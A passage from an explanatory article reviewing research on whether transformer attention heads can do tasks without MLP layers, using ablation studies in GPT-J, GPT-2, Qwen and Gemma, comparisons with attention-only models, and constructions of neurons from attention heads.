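The first term depends only on $a$, the second only on $b$, and the third is a constant for each candidate. The score is highest at $c = a + b$, so a model could add by summing one contribution from each number. But for $7 + 8$, the score is 225 at 15 and 224 at both 14 and 16, so a small error in the model's representation of either number would produce a wrong answer.

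Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models mainly use another method. They studied three models and worked out the details in GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. It got 80.5% of 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 right. GPT-J represents a number partly by its position on a line and partly by its positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, all numbers that end in 7 are at the same point on the circle with period 10. They give preliminary evidence that the line alone is too noisy for GPT-J to add accurately.

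On a circle with period $T$, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and this requires multiplication:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

Summing or averaging the two numbers' points is not enough to find the last digit of their sum with a linear readout. On the circle with period 10, 2 and 3 are at $(0.31, 0.95)$ and $(-0.31, 0.95)$, which sum to $(0, 1.90)$. The points for 7 and 8 are opposite these, at $(-0.31, -0.95)$ and $(0.31, -0.95)$, and sum to $(0, -1.90)$. Both $2 + 3$ and $7 + 8$ end in 5, but a linear readout that raises "ends in 5" for the first sum must lower it for the second. A nonlinear layer after the heads can solve this, as could heads that recompute their attention weights from products of the two numbers' vectors.

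In GPT-J, the MLP layers seem to provide the nonlinear step. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with activation patching, which restores activity instead of removing it. They ran a prompt in which the first number was wrong, replaced outputs at the last token with those from a run with the right number, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. Restoring 11 of the 28 MLP layers (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) achieved 95% of the effect of restoring all 28. Restoring 20 of the 448 attention heads achieved 83.9% of the effect of restoring all 448.

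The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show how much MLP layers contribute relative to heads. The 95% figure also doesn't mean that the model could add with only those eleven layers running, because their saved outputs come from a run in which heads had already brought the right numbers to the last token. The evidence that MLP layers contribute more than attention layers comes from comparing their effects directly. The MLP layers had larger effects overall and produced most of the effect that reached the logits without passing through another component.

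Eleven of the 20 heads mostly carry the two numbers to the last token, where MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of the sum. MLPs 19 to 27 then turn the sum into an answer. Five heads in the later layers also write the sum to the logits, but they read it from earlier MLP layers. A test of direct effects would correctly find that these heads write the answer, even though MLP layers computed it. The remaining four heads do some of both jobs and may help to compute the sum.

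Kantamneni and Tegmark also ablated MLPs, but they replaced individual neurons instead of whole layers. When they kept 4,587 MLP neurons, about 1% of the total, and replaced each of the others with its average, the model still completed 80% of the addition prompts. Nearly all the MLP neurons can therefore be constant during addition. The test doesn't show this for the 1% they kept, which they selected for their estimated effect on the answer.

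They could not isolate the multiplication itself, so the exact mechanism remains uncertain. They also cite a rival account in which specific neurons apply a collection of rules of thumb rather than one general algorithm. In both accounts, the arithmetic happens in MLP neurons.

### Recalling a fact

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to use a fact it learned in training. Much of the research on where in the model this happens goes back to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-J and the largest GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters). It used only facts that the models got right, 1,209 of them for GPT-2.

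They first multiplied the residual stream at the subject's last token, "Music" in this example, by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 highest-ranked words. The attribute rate is the share of these words that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, not counting common words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The rate approached 50% in the upper layers. With token embeddings alone, it averaged 19.3% even for the subject's highest-scoring token.

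Geva and colleagues then zeroed the MLP outputs at that position in ten consecutive layers and measured the attribute rate at layer 40. Ablating the early MLP layers reduced the rate by about 88% on average, while ablating attention layers in the same way reduced it by less than 30%, so the early MLP layers supply most of the associated words.

Heads then retrieve the answer from this position. In 68.2% of the queries, at least one attention layer's output at the last token had the model's eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The heads do more than copy the highest-ranked word, because on average the answer ranked only about 1,000th at the subject's position when an attention layer extracted it. But they depend on the earlier processing. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers an earlier version of the subject's representation, extraction succeeded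 in up to 50% fewer queries.

For these facts, heads often write the answer, but they probably can't produce it without MLP layers. The 88% figure is only indirect evidence that the MLP layers are needed, because it measures how many words related to the subject are present at one position rather than how often the model still predicts "Apple". A model could lose most of the related words but keep the one that answers the question, or keep many but lose that one.

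Zeroing ten MLP layers in a row may also do general damage and make multiplying by the unembedding matrix less informative. Replacing the MLP outputs with their averages over other subjects would better test whether the model needs what the MLPs compute about this subject.

### Why two tests disagree about Qwen

Geva and colleagues studied models from 2019 and 2021. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended the research to 17 models, including Llama and Qwen models and versions of both that DeepSeek had trained further. They used 100 facts that the models knew and again concentrated on the subject's last token. Their main conclusion is that in Qwen models the early attention layers contribute more to recalling facts than the MLP layers do. Two of their three tests support this conclusion, and the third supports the opposite.

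The first test added noise to the subject's embedding, which made the right answer less likely, then restored one layer's original output at a time to measure how much of the answer's probability returned. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers recovered the most probability. In Qwen models, restoring early attention layers had a strong effect, much of it from a single layer.

The second test, which they call severing, checks whether a layer is necessary for that recovery. They restored the whole hidden state at the subject's last token but kept chosen attention or MLP outputs at their noisy values. The table gives the share of the recovery that disappeared when they severed the layers with the most concentrated effects.

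| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |

By this measure, the MLP layers matter far more than attention in every model, including both Qwen models. In the third test, a version of Geva and colleagues' ablation, Choe and colleagues set attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the top 50 words were related to the subject, accepting words with similar meanings as well as exact matches. This time, ablating the early attention layers caused a large drop in the Qwen models.

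Choe and colleagues trust the third test more. They argue that severing an MLP layer interrupts the flow of information directly because the layer works on each token separately, whereas information can take another route when one attention layer is severed. These other routes explain how the first two tests can both be right. Restoring an attention layer's output helps a lot when it is the only clean signal in a noisy run, but when the rest of the hidden state is clean too, it may already contain the same information, which makes the attention layer's output redundant.

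But severing and zeroing also differ in ways unrelated to alternative routes. Severing inserts a value from a noisy run, which keeps whatever the layer adds regardless of the subject, while zeroing removes that constant part too. If later layers in Qwen rely on a constant from early attention, zeroing would do great damage even if attention supplied no information about the subject. Zeroing also affected five layers in a row, and one test measured the probability of the right answer while the other measured the number of related words. Replacing the same five attention outputs with averages and measuring both outcomes would show which of these differences matters.

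The division between model families also has exceptions. LLaMA-3.2-3B lost many related words when its early attention layers were zeroed, unlike the larger LLaMA-3.1-8B. Restoring early attention had a substantial effect in GPT-2 Large. One DeepSeek version of Qwen gave inconsistent results, and another relied on both attention and MLP layers.

Severing the MLP layers removed more than four fifths of the recovery in both Qwen models in the table. Choe and colleagues' results therefore don't support the claim that attention alone recalls facts, even if early attention is as important in Qwen as they believe. Qwen may need early attention in addition to its MLP layers.

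### A current model reading medical images

Most of these experiments used models that are now several years old, and all of them scored a narrow set of answers. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026), a study of unstable gradients, includes a small MLP ablation in Gemma-4-12B, a recent Google model with 48 layers. The prompts contained two or three CT images and asked the model to locate a liver lesion. Lee set MLP outputs to zero in the model before any fine-tuning and measured the cross-entropy on 80 correct answers. The intact model's cross-entropy was 0.653.

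| MLP outputs set to zero | Change in loss | Answers that became less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 19–21, text tokens | +0.678 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 19–21, image tokens | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
| Layers 19–21, all tokens | +0.696 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 4–6, image tokens | +0.621 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 13–15, image tokens | +0.011 | 38 of 80 |
| Layers 28–30, image tokens | −0.045 | 23 of 80 |
| Layers 40–42, image tokens | +0.377 | 80 of 80 |

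A loss increase of 0.678 nats roughly halves the probability of the correct continuation, while an increase of 0.044 nats lowers it by about 4%. The three MLP layers are therefore important at text tokens but nearly dispensable at image tokens, even though images make up most of the prompt. Ablating these layers at every position would raise the loss by 0.696 nats without showing that nearly all of the increase came from the text tokens.

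Part of the contrast may arise because the text includes the answer, so ablating MLP layers at text tokens affects the positions where the model makes its predictions. Ablating them at image tokens can affect the answer only if heads later read from those positions, and by the middle layers the heads may already have read most of the relevant image information. The large effect of layers 4 to 6 at image tokens fits this explanation, but the effect of layers 40 to 42 does not fit well.

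Lee also zeroed layers 19, 20 and 21 one at a time at image tokens. The loss changed by +0.003, −0.058 and −0.002, a total of −0.057. Zeroing all three together raised the loss by 0.044. These effects are small, but the separate effects don't sum to the joint effect, so we also can't sum the small effects of the middle groups to predict the effect of zeroing all the middle MLP layers at image tokens.

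Lee warns that results from one task and an untuned model do not show that these MLP layers are unused in general. The result is also a poor estimate for ordinary text, since the answers are coordinates and the prompts are mostly image patches. One advantage over the older experiments is that it uses the loss on the whole correct answer.

### The results by task

None of these experiments clearly shows that a model's attention heads were enough to produce its predictions when all its MLP layers were removed or held constant. Several support weaker claims about what heads do while the MLP layers are running.

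| Task and model | Method | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL, small fine-tuned models | Heads intact, MLP outputs replaced by means | First MLP layer important; performance lost on third-level queries | Evidence against heads being enough with constant MLP outputs on harder queries |
| Text-to-SQL, two-layer model | 14 of 32 heads kept, MLP layers running | 85.4% recovered accuracy, against 54.55% for random heads | Some heads are enough while MLP layers run |
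| Later year, GPT-2 small | Counterfactual values outside the circuit | About 89% of the score kept | Heads deliver the start year; MLPs 8 to 11 do most of the comparison |
| Addition, GPT-J | Original outputs restored at the last token | 11 of 28 MLP layers give 95% of the effect of all 28 | Heads deliver the numbers; MLP layers do most of the addition |
| Factual recall, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters | Zeros in ten consecutive layers, subject's last token | Related words down about 88% for early MLP layers, under 30% for attention | Heads often write the answer but depend on earlier MLP layers |
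| Factual recall, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Noisy values kept in selected layers, subject's last token | 83.55% of recovery lost for MLP, 8.25% for attention | MLP layers are necessary for the recovery |
| Factual recall, Qwen models | Zeros in five consecutive layers, subject's last token | Large drop in related words for early attention | Early attention may also be necessary |
| Locating a lesion, Gemma-4-12B | Zeros in MLP layers 19 to 21 | Loss up 0.678 at text tokens, 0.044 at image tokens | The need for MLP layers depends on the position |

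## Comparison with models trained without MLP layers

GPT-2 small fails at indirect object identification (IOI) without most of its MLP layers, but Adhikari's tiny attention-only models learned a simplified version of the task perfectly. These results are compatible because ablating MLP layers shows what a trained model relies on, while training a model without them shows what attention can learn to do. GPT-2's heads learned from a residual stream that always contained MLP outputs, so training put little pressure on them to learn anything the MLP layers already supplied. In an attention-only model, the heads have to learn those functions or the model lacks them.

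### Three ways to match the models

A model trained without MLP layers also has fewer parameters and uses less computation per token. In a study published in July 2026, Ndubuaku and colleagues controlled for these differences one at a time by comparing a 20-layer attention-only model with three standard models of the same width, each matched to it in one respect. The attention-only model had 24.13 million parameters and took about 0.40 billion operations per token to train. After 105 billion tokens of training, its loss on held-out text was 2.0685.

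| Matched on | Layers in the standard model | Parameters | Operations per token | Standard model's lead in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87.06 million | 0.72 billion | 0.470 |
| Training compute | 9 | 43 million | 0.39 billion | 0.263 |
| Parameter count | 4 | 24.12 million | 0.20 billion | 0.0055 and 0.0054 in two pairs of runs |

At equal depth, the models differ in design only in whether their blocks have MLP layers. But deleting those layers removes 72% of the standard model's parameters, so the standard model's lead may come partly from its size. A lead of 0.470 nats means the standard model assigns the right token about 1.6 times the probability that the model without MLP layers does, on a geometric average.

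To match the parameter counts, the researchers used the freed parameters for more attention layers. In these models, an attention layer of width $d$ has $3d^2$ parameters, because pairs of query heads share their keys and values. An MLP layer has $12d^2$, because it has an extra gating matrix. One standard block therefore has as many parameters as five attention layers, and four standard blocks match the 20-layer attention-only model. A standard model that matches its compute has more than four blocks but fewer than 20. Comparing every token with all the earlier ones takes computation but no parameters, so a standard model, which has fewer attention layers, can have more parameters for the same compute.

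The standard model's tiny lead at equal parameter count is calculated without a third pair of runs, in which the attention-only model finished 0.049 nats ahead. The standard model in that pair had stayed within 0.002 nats of another run until it became unstable near the end of training. Excluding the pair is reasonable, but averaging all three pairs would put the attention-only model ahead by 0.013 nats. The lead also depends on how long the models train. In separate runs for each length, it was 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens and 0.019 after 30 billion.

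The equal-depth comparison is the closest of the three to MLP ablation, since ablation doesn't add attention layers. The near-tie at equal parameter count shows that a deep stack of attention layers can replace a shallow standard model, but not that a standard model's attention layers would suffice without its MLP layers.

### Where the attention-only models fall behind

Most of the training text came from SYNTH, a synthetic corpus in which each document has a query, a reasoning section and an answer. Ndubuaku and colleagues measured the loss on each part for the models with equal parameter counts. After 105 billion training tokens, the attention-only model's loss was 0.038 nats higher on the queries, but 0.004 nats lower on the reasoning and 0.007 nats lower on the answers. Queries make up only 5.8% of the tokens, so the attention-only model's overall loss on this sample was 0.0025 nats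 lower. The models had already seen nearly all of these documents in training, which is one reason this result differs from the result on held-out text.

The researchers predicted that the deficit would be largest on answers that require memorization. When that prediction failed, they proposed that MLP layers help most where the context provides little information and the model has to rely on knowledge in its weights. This fits the factual-recall experiments, in which early MLP layers supplied many of the words associated with a subject. But their proofs suggest another explanation. An attention-only network is almost linear when it has only one token to read, so it may also be worse at processing a word before much context has accumulated. The losses on queries don't distinguish between these two explanations.

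Two benchmarks seemed to support the explanation based on knowledge. SciQ supplies a passage containing the answer to each science question, and the attention-only models got 74.2% right against 66.1% for the standard models. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and the standard models got 13.4% right against 11.1% for the attention-only models. However, when the researchers trained one pair of models on educational web pages, the two scored almost the same on SciQ (70.5% and 70.7%), and the attention-only model did better on LAMBADA (20.3% against 18.1%). They conclude that whether a task depends on stored knowledge varies with the training text. The near-tie on SciQ suggests that the attention-only models' earlier advantage on that benchmark may also depend on the synthetic training text.

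When a model is trained without MLP layers, its attention heads may take over some of the work those layers would have done. In standard models, the matrices that write the MLP outputs kept spreading over more directions for most of training. In attention-only models, the heads' output matrices did this instead. Ndubuaku and colleagues interpret this as storage moving from the MLP layers to the heads.

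None of the models had more than 87 million parameters, and only one pair was trained on natural web text. All the models scored at about chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The authors all work at one company, Cactus Compute, so an independent replication with larger models would be useful.

### Larger models, less training

Gerber (2025), in *Attention Is Not All You Need*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with models of about 320 million parameters. He removed the MLP layers' weight matrices and tried to make up for the lost parameters with wider or additional blocks.

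| Model | Parameters | Loss on book text | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 24 blocks | 323 million | 4.259 | 3.001 |
| No MLP weights, 24 blocks | 121 million | 4.610 | 3.446 |
| No MLP weights, 24 wider blocks | 322 million | 4.495 | 3.333 |
| No MLP weights, 72 blocks | 322 million | 4.720 | 3.506 |

At equal parameter count, the models without MLP weights were 0.24 to 0.51 nats worse. Adding attention layers made them worse than the 24-block model, which has far fewer parameters.

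Training probably explains much of the disagreement. Gerber trained each model once on each dataset, using the same learning-rate schedule for all of them, and his first settings made gradients vanish in the models with fewer linear layers. His training sets held about 37 million and 131 million tokens, while the smaller models in the 2026 study trained on 105 billion, and the gap shrank as training went on. Ndubuaku and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. Their attention-only model diverged when they stopped normalizing its queries and keys. Still, these two studies do not rule out that the gap grows with model size. Gerber's models also kept a GELU function after each attention layer, so they were not strictly attention-only.

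*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) reports less harm from leaving out MLP layers. One of its models is GPT-2's base version without the MLP layers. When both were trained on web text, the version with MLP layers trained faster. But adding MLP layers to the paper's own attention-only design did not improve its results on text collections it had not been trained on.

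### Freezing layers instead of removing them

A less drastic method keeps the MLP layers but never trains them. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze different parts of a transformer at their random starting values and trained the rest. They froze the MLP layers in one version and the query and key matrices in another. In a third, which they call MixiT, a fixed random matrix mixes the positions in the same way for every input.

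| | Standard | MLP layers frozen | Queries and keys frozen | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of repeats | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieving a value from the prompt | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Memorizing random pairs | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Bits memorized per trained parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

In the retrieval task, the prompt lists up to 30 key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model has to give the matching value. The memorization task uses 262,144 random pairs that the model can learn only from training. Models with frozen MLP layers were almost perfect at finding answers in the prompt but poor at memorizing. They had only half as many trained parameters, but even per parameter (last row), they memorized less than half as much as the standard model.

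These results fit the idea that heads can handle copying while MLP layers store knowledge. However, a frozen MLP layer still applies a random nonlinear function to each token, and the heads can learn to use its output. The near-perfect retrieval scores therefore don't show that attention alone is enough. Dong and colleagues also give no language-modelling result for the version with frozen MLP layers.

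Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, removed the MLP layers entirely for a numerical task. Each prompt lists pairs $(x, y)$ that follow $y = \beta x + u$, where $\beta$ stays the same and the noise $u$ varies. The model has to infer $\beta$ from the other pairs and predict what $y$ would have been in one pair if $x$ had been different. For example, if $\beta = 2$ and the pair is $(3, 7)$, the noise is 1, so changing $x$ to 5 gives 11.

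The attention-only models had much the same loss curve as a standard transformer, although the smaller ones ended with a higher loss. Models with only MLP layers learned nothing, as expected. Because the researchers trained each model separately, the standard transformer may still use its MLP layers for this task.

### Evidence about induction heads

Ablations of heads are also easier to interpret in models trained without MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads account for in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They trained small models of one to six layers with and without MLP layers, and also studied standard models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also graded the strength of their evidence.

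| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mainly from ablating heads, which the researchers did only in the small models. In the large models, they relied on other observations, such as induction heads forming at the stage of training when in-context learning improves sharply.

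"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as weaker for models with MLP layers than for attention-only models, because the effects of the heads are no longer additive when MLP layers are present. In an attention-only model, all in-context learning has to come from the heads. If the experimenter freezes the attention patterns, ablating a head subtracts the terms that involve it from the logits, apart from the effect of the last normalization.

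In a model with MLP layers, removing a head can overstate or understate its importance. Even if the head had no meaningful role, removing it may shift the input of later neurons and stop them working properly, which makes the head look important. An MLP layer may also use information from two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so each head looks unimportant when removed alone.

These experiments remove heads and leave any MLP layers running, so even the results graded strong don't show that heads are enough in a standard model. Models can also do the same copying in different ways. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a second kind of induction in GPT-2, in which an earlier head copies the position of a word's previous occurrence and the induction head attends one place further on. Their small models can't use this method because they don't add position information to the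 residual stream.

### Building a neuron from an attention head

Whether attention alone can do a task also depends on how many heads the model may have. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that one attention head can reproduce one MLP neuron exactly if the neuron uses the SiLU function:

$$\text{SiLU}(s) = s\,\sigma(s), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

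Suppose the neuron computes a number $s$ from the residual stream and adds $\text{SiLU}(s)\,w$ back, where $w$ is its output vector. To replace it, add a special "bias" token to the sequence and build a head that can attend only to the current token and the bias token. Give the current token an attention score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-s$. The softmax then gives the current token a weight of

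$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-s}} = \sigma(s)$$

The head's output is $s\,w$ for the current token and zero for the bias token. The attention weight on the current token is $\sigma(s)$, so the head's total output is $\sigma(s)\,s\,w$, which is exactly the neuron's output. If $s = 2$, the weight is 0.88 and the total is $1.76w$. If $s = -2$, the weight is 0.12 and the total is $-0.24w$. The method also works approximately for GPT-2, which uses GELU, because a rescaled SiLU stays within about 0.02 of GELU.

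All of the construction's nonlinearity is in the attention weight, so it is compatible with attention being linear once the patterns are fixed. But it needs one head per neuron, and Huben and Morris calculate that GPT-3, which has 96 heads per layer, would need another 49,152 in each layer. By their count, the MLP layers have twice as many parameters as the attention layers but are about 500 times as large when measured in heads.

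GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers, so converting each neuron into an attention head would add 36,864 heads to the original 144. The converted model would contain only attention layers and still do IOI. Attention can therefore account for the predictions of almost any transformer if the number of heads is unlimited, so knowing that it can explains little about how a given model works. Ablating GPT-2's MLP layers tests whether its original 144 heads are enough on their own.

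The construction can't explain the near-tie at equal parameter count in the 2026 study, because that attention-only model had only 160 heads, too few to copy the standard model's 8,192 MLP neurons one for one. Huben and Morris's proof shows only that suitable weights exist. The heads need an unusual restriction on where they attend, and building that restriction into the weights of a GPT-2 model would take values of around 1.6 billion, which would interfere with training.

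### When ablation and training disagree

If a trained model fails a task without its MLP layers but an attention-only model learns the task, attention could have done the work but the trained model does it differently. For IOI, Adhikari's result therefore doesn't rescue an explanation of GPT-2 small that leaves out the MLP layers. The ablation may also have done general damage, and a matched attention-only model can help to measure how much of the loss comes from removing MLPs after the heads have learned to work with them:

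$$L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}} = (L_{\text{attention-only}} - L_{\text{intact}}) + (L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{attention-only}})$$

Each $L$ is a loss on the same text, and the attention-only model has the same attention layers as the intact model but was trained without MLPs. In the 2026 study, the equal-depth models have losses of 1.60 for the standard model and 2.07 for the attention-only model. If ablating the standard model's MLP layers raised its loss to 5.00, the total damage would be 3.40 nats. Of this, 0.47 would reflect what attention layers of this size failed to learn by themselves, and the other 2.93 would arise because the standard model's heads had learned to work with MLP layers. Ndubuaku and colleagues don't report this ablation, but they released the trained models, so other researchers could run it.

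If a model can still do the task with every MLP output held constant, but an attention-only model of the same design fails to learn it, the mismatch points to a problem with training. The ablated model is itself an attention-only model with some fixed vectors added, so weights that solve the task exist, but training didn't reach them. The learning rate may be wrong, or MLP layers may help the heads develop even if the finished model no longer needs them. This reasoning doesn't apply if the ablated run reused attention patterns from the intact model.

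When both models fail, MLP layers are probably necessary for a model with that many heads and that much training. More heads or longer training could still change the result.

The evidence that attention heads alone can account for a prediction is strongest when both the ablated model and the model trained without MLP layers get it right, but the two may use different circuits. A researcher could check by comparing where their heads attend on the same prompts and then ablating the heads that seem to correspond. If removing the name mover heads stops only one of the models from predicting "Mary", the attention-only model is a poor guide to how the model trained with MLP layers makes that prediction.
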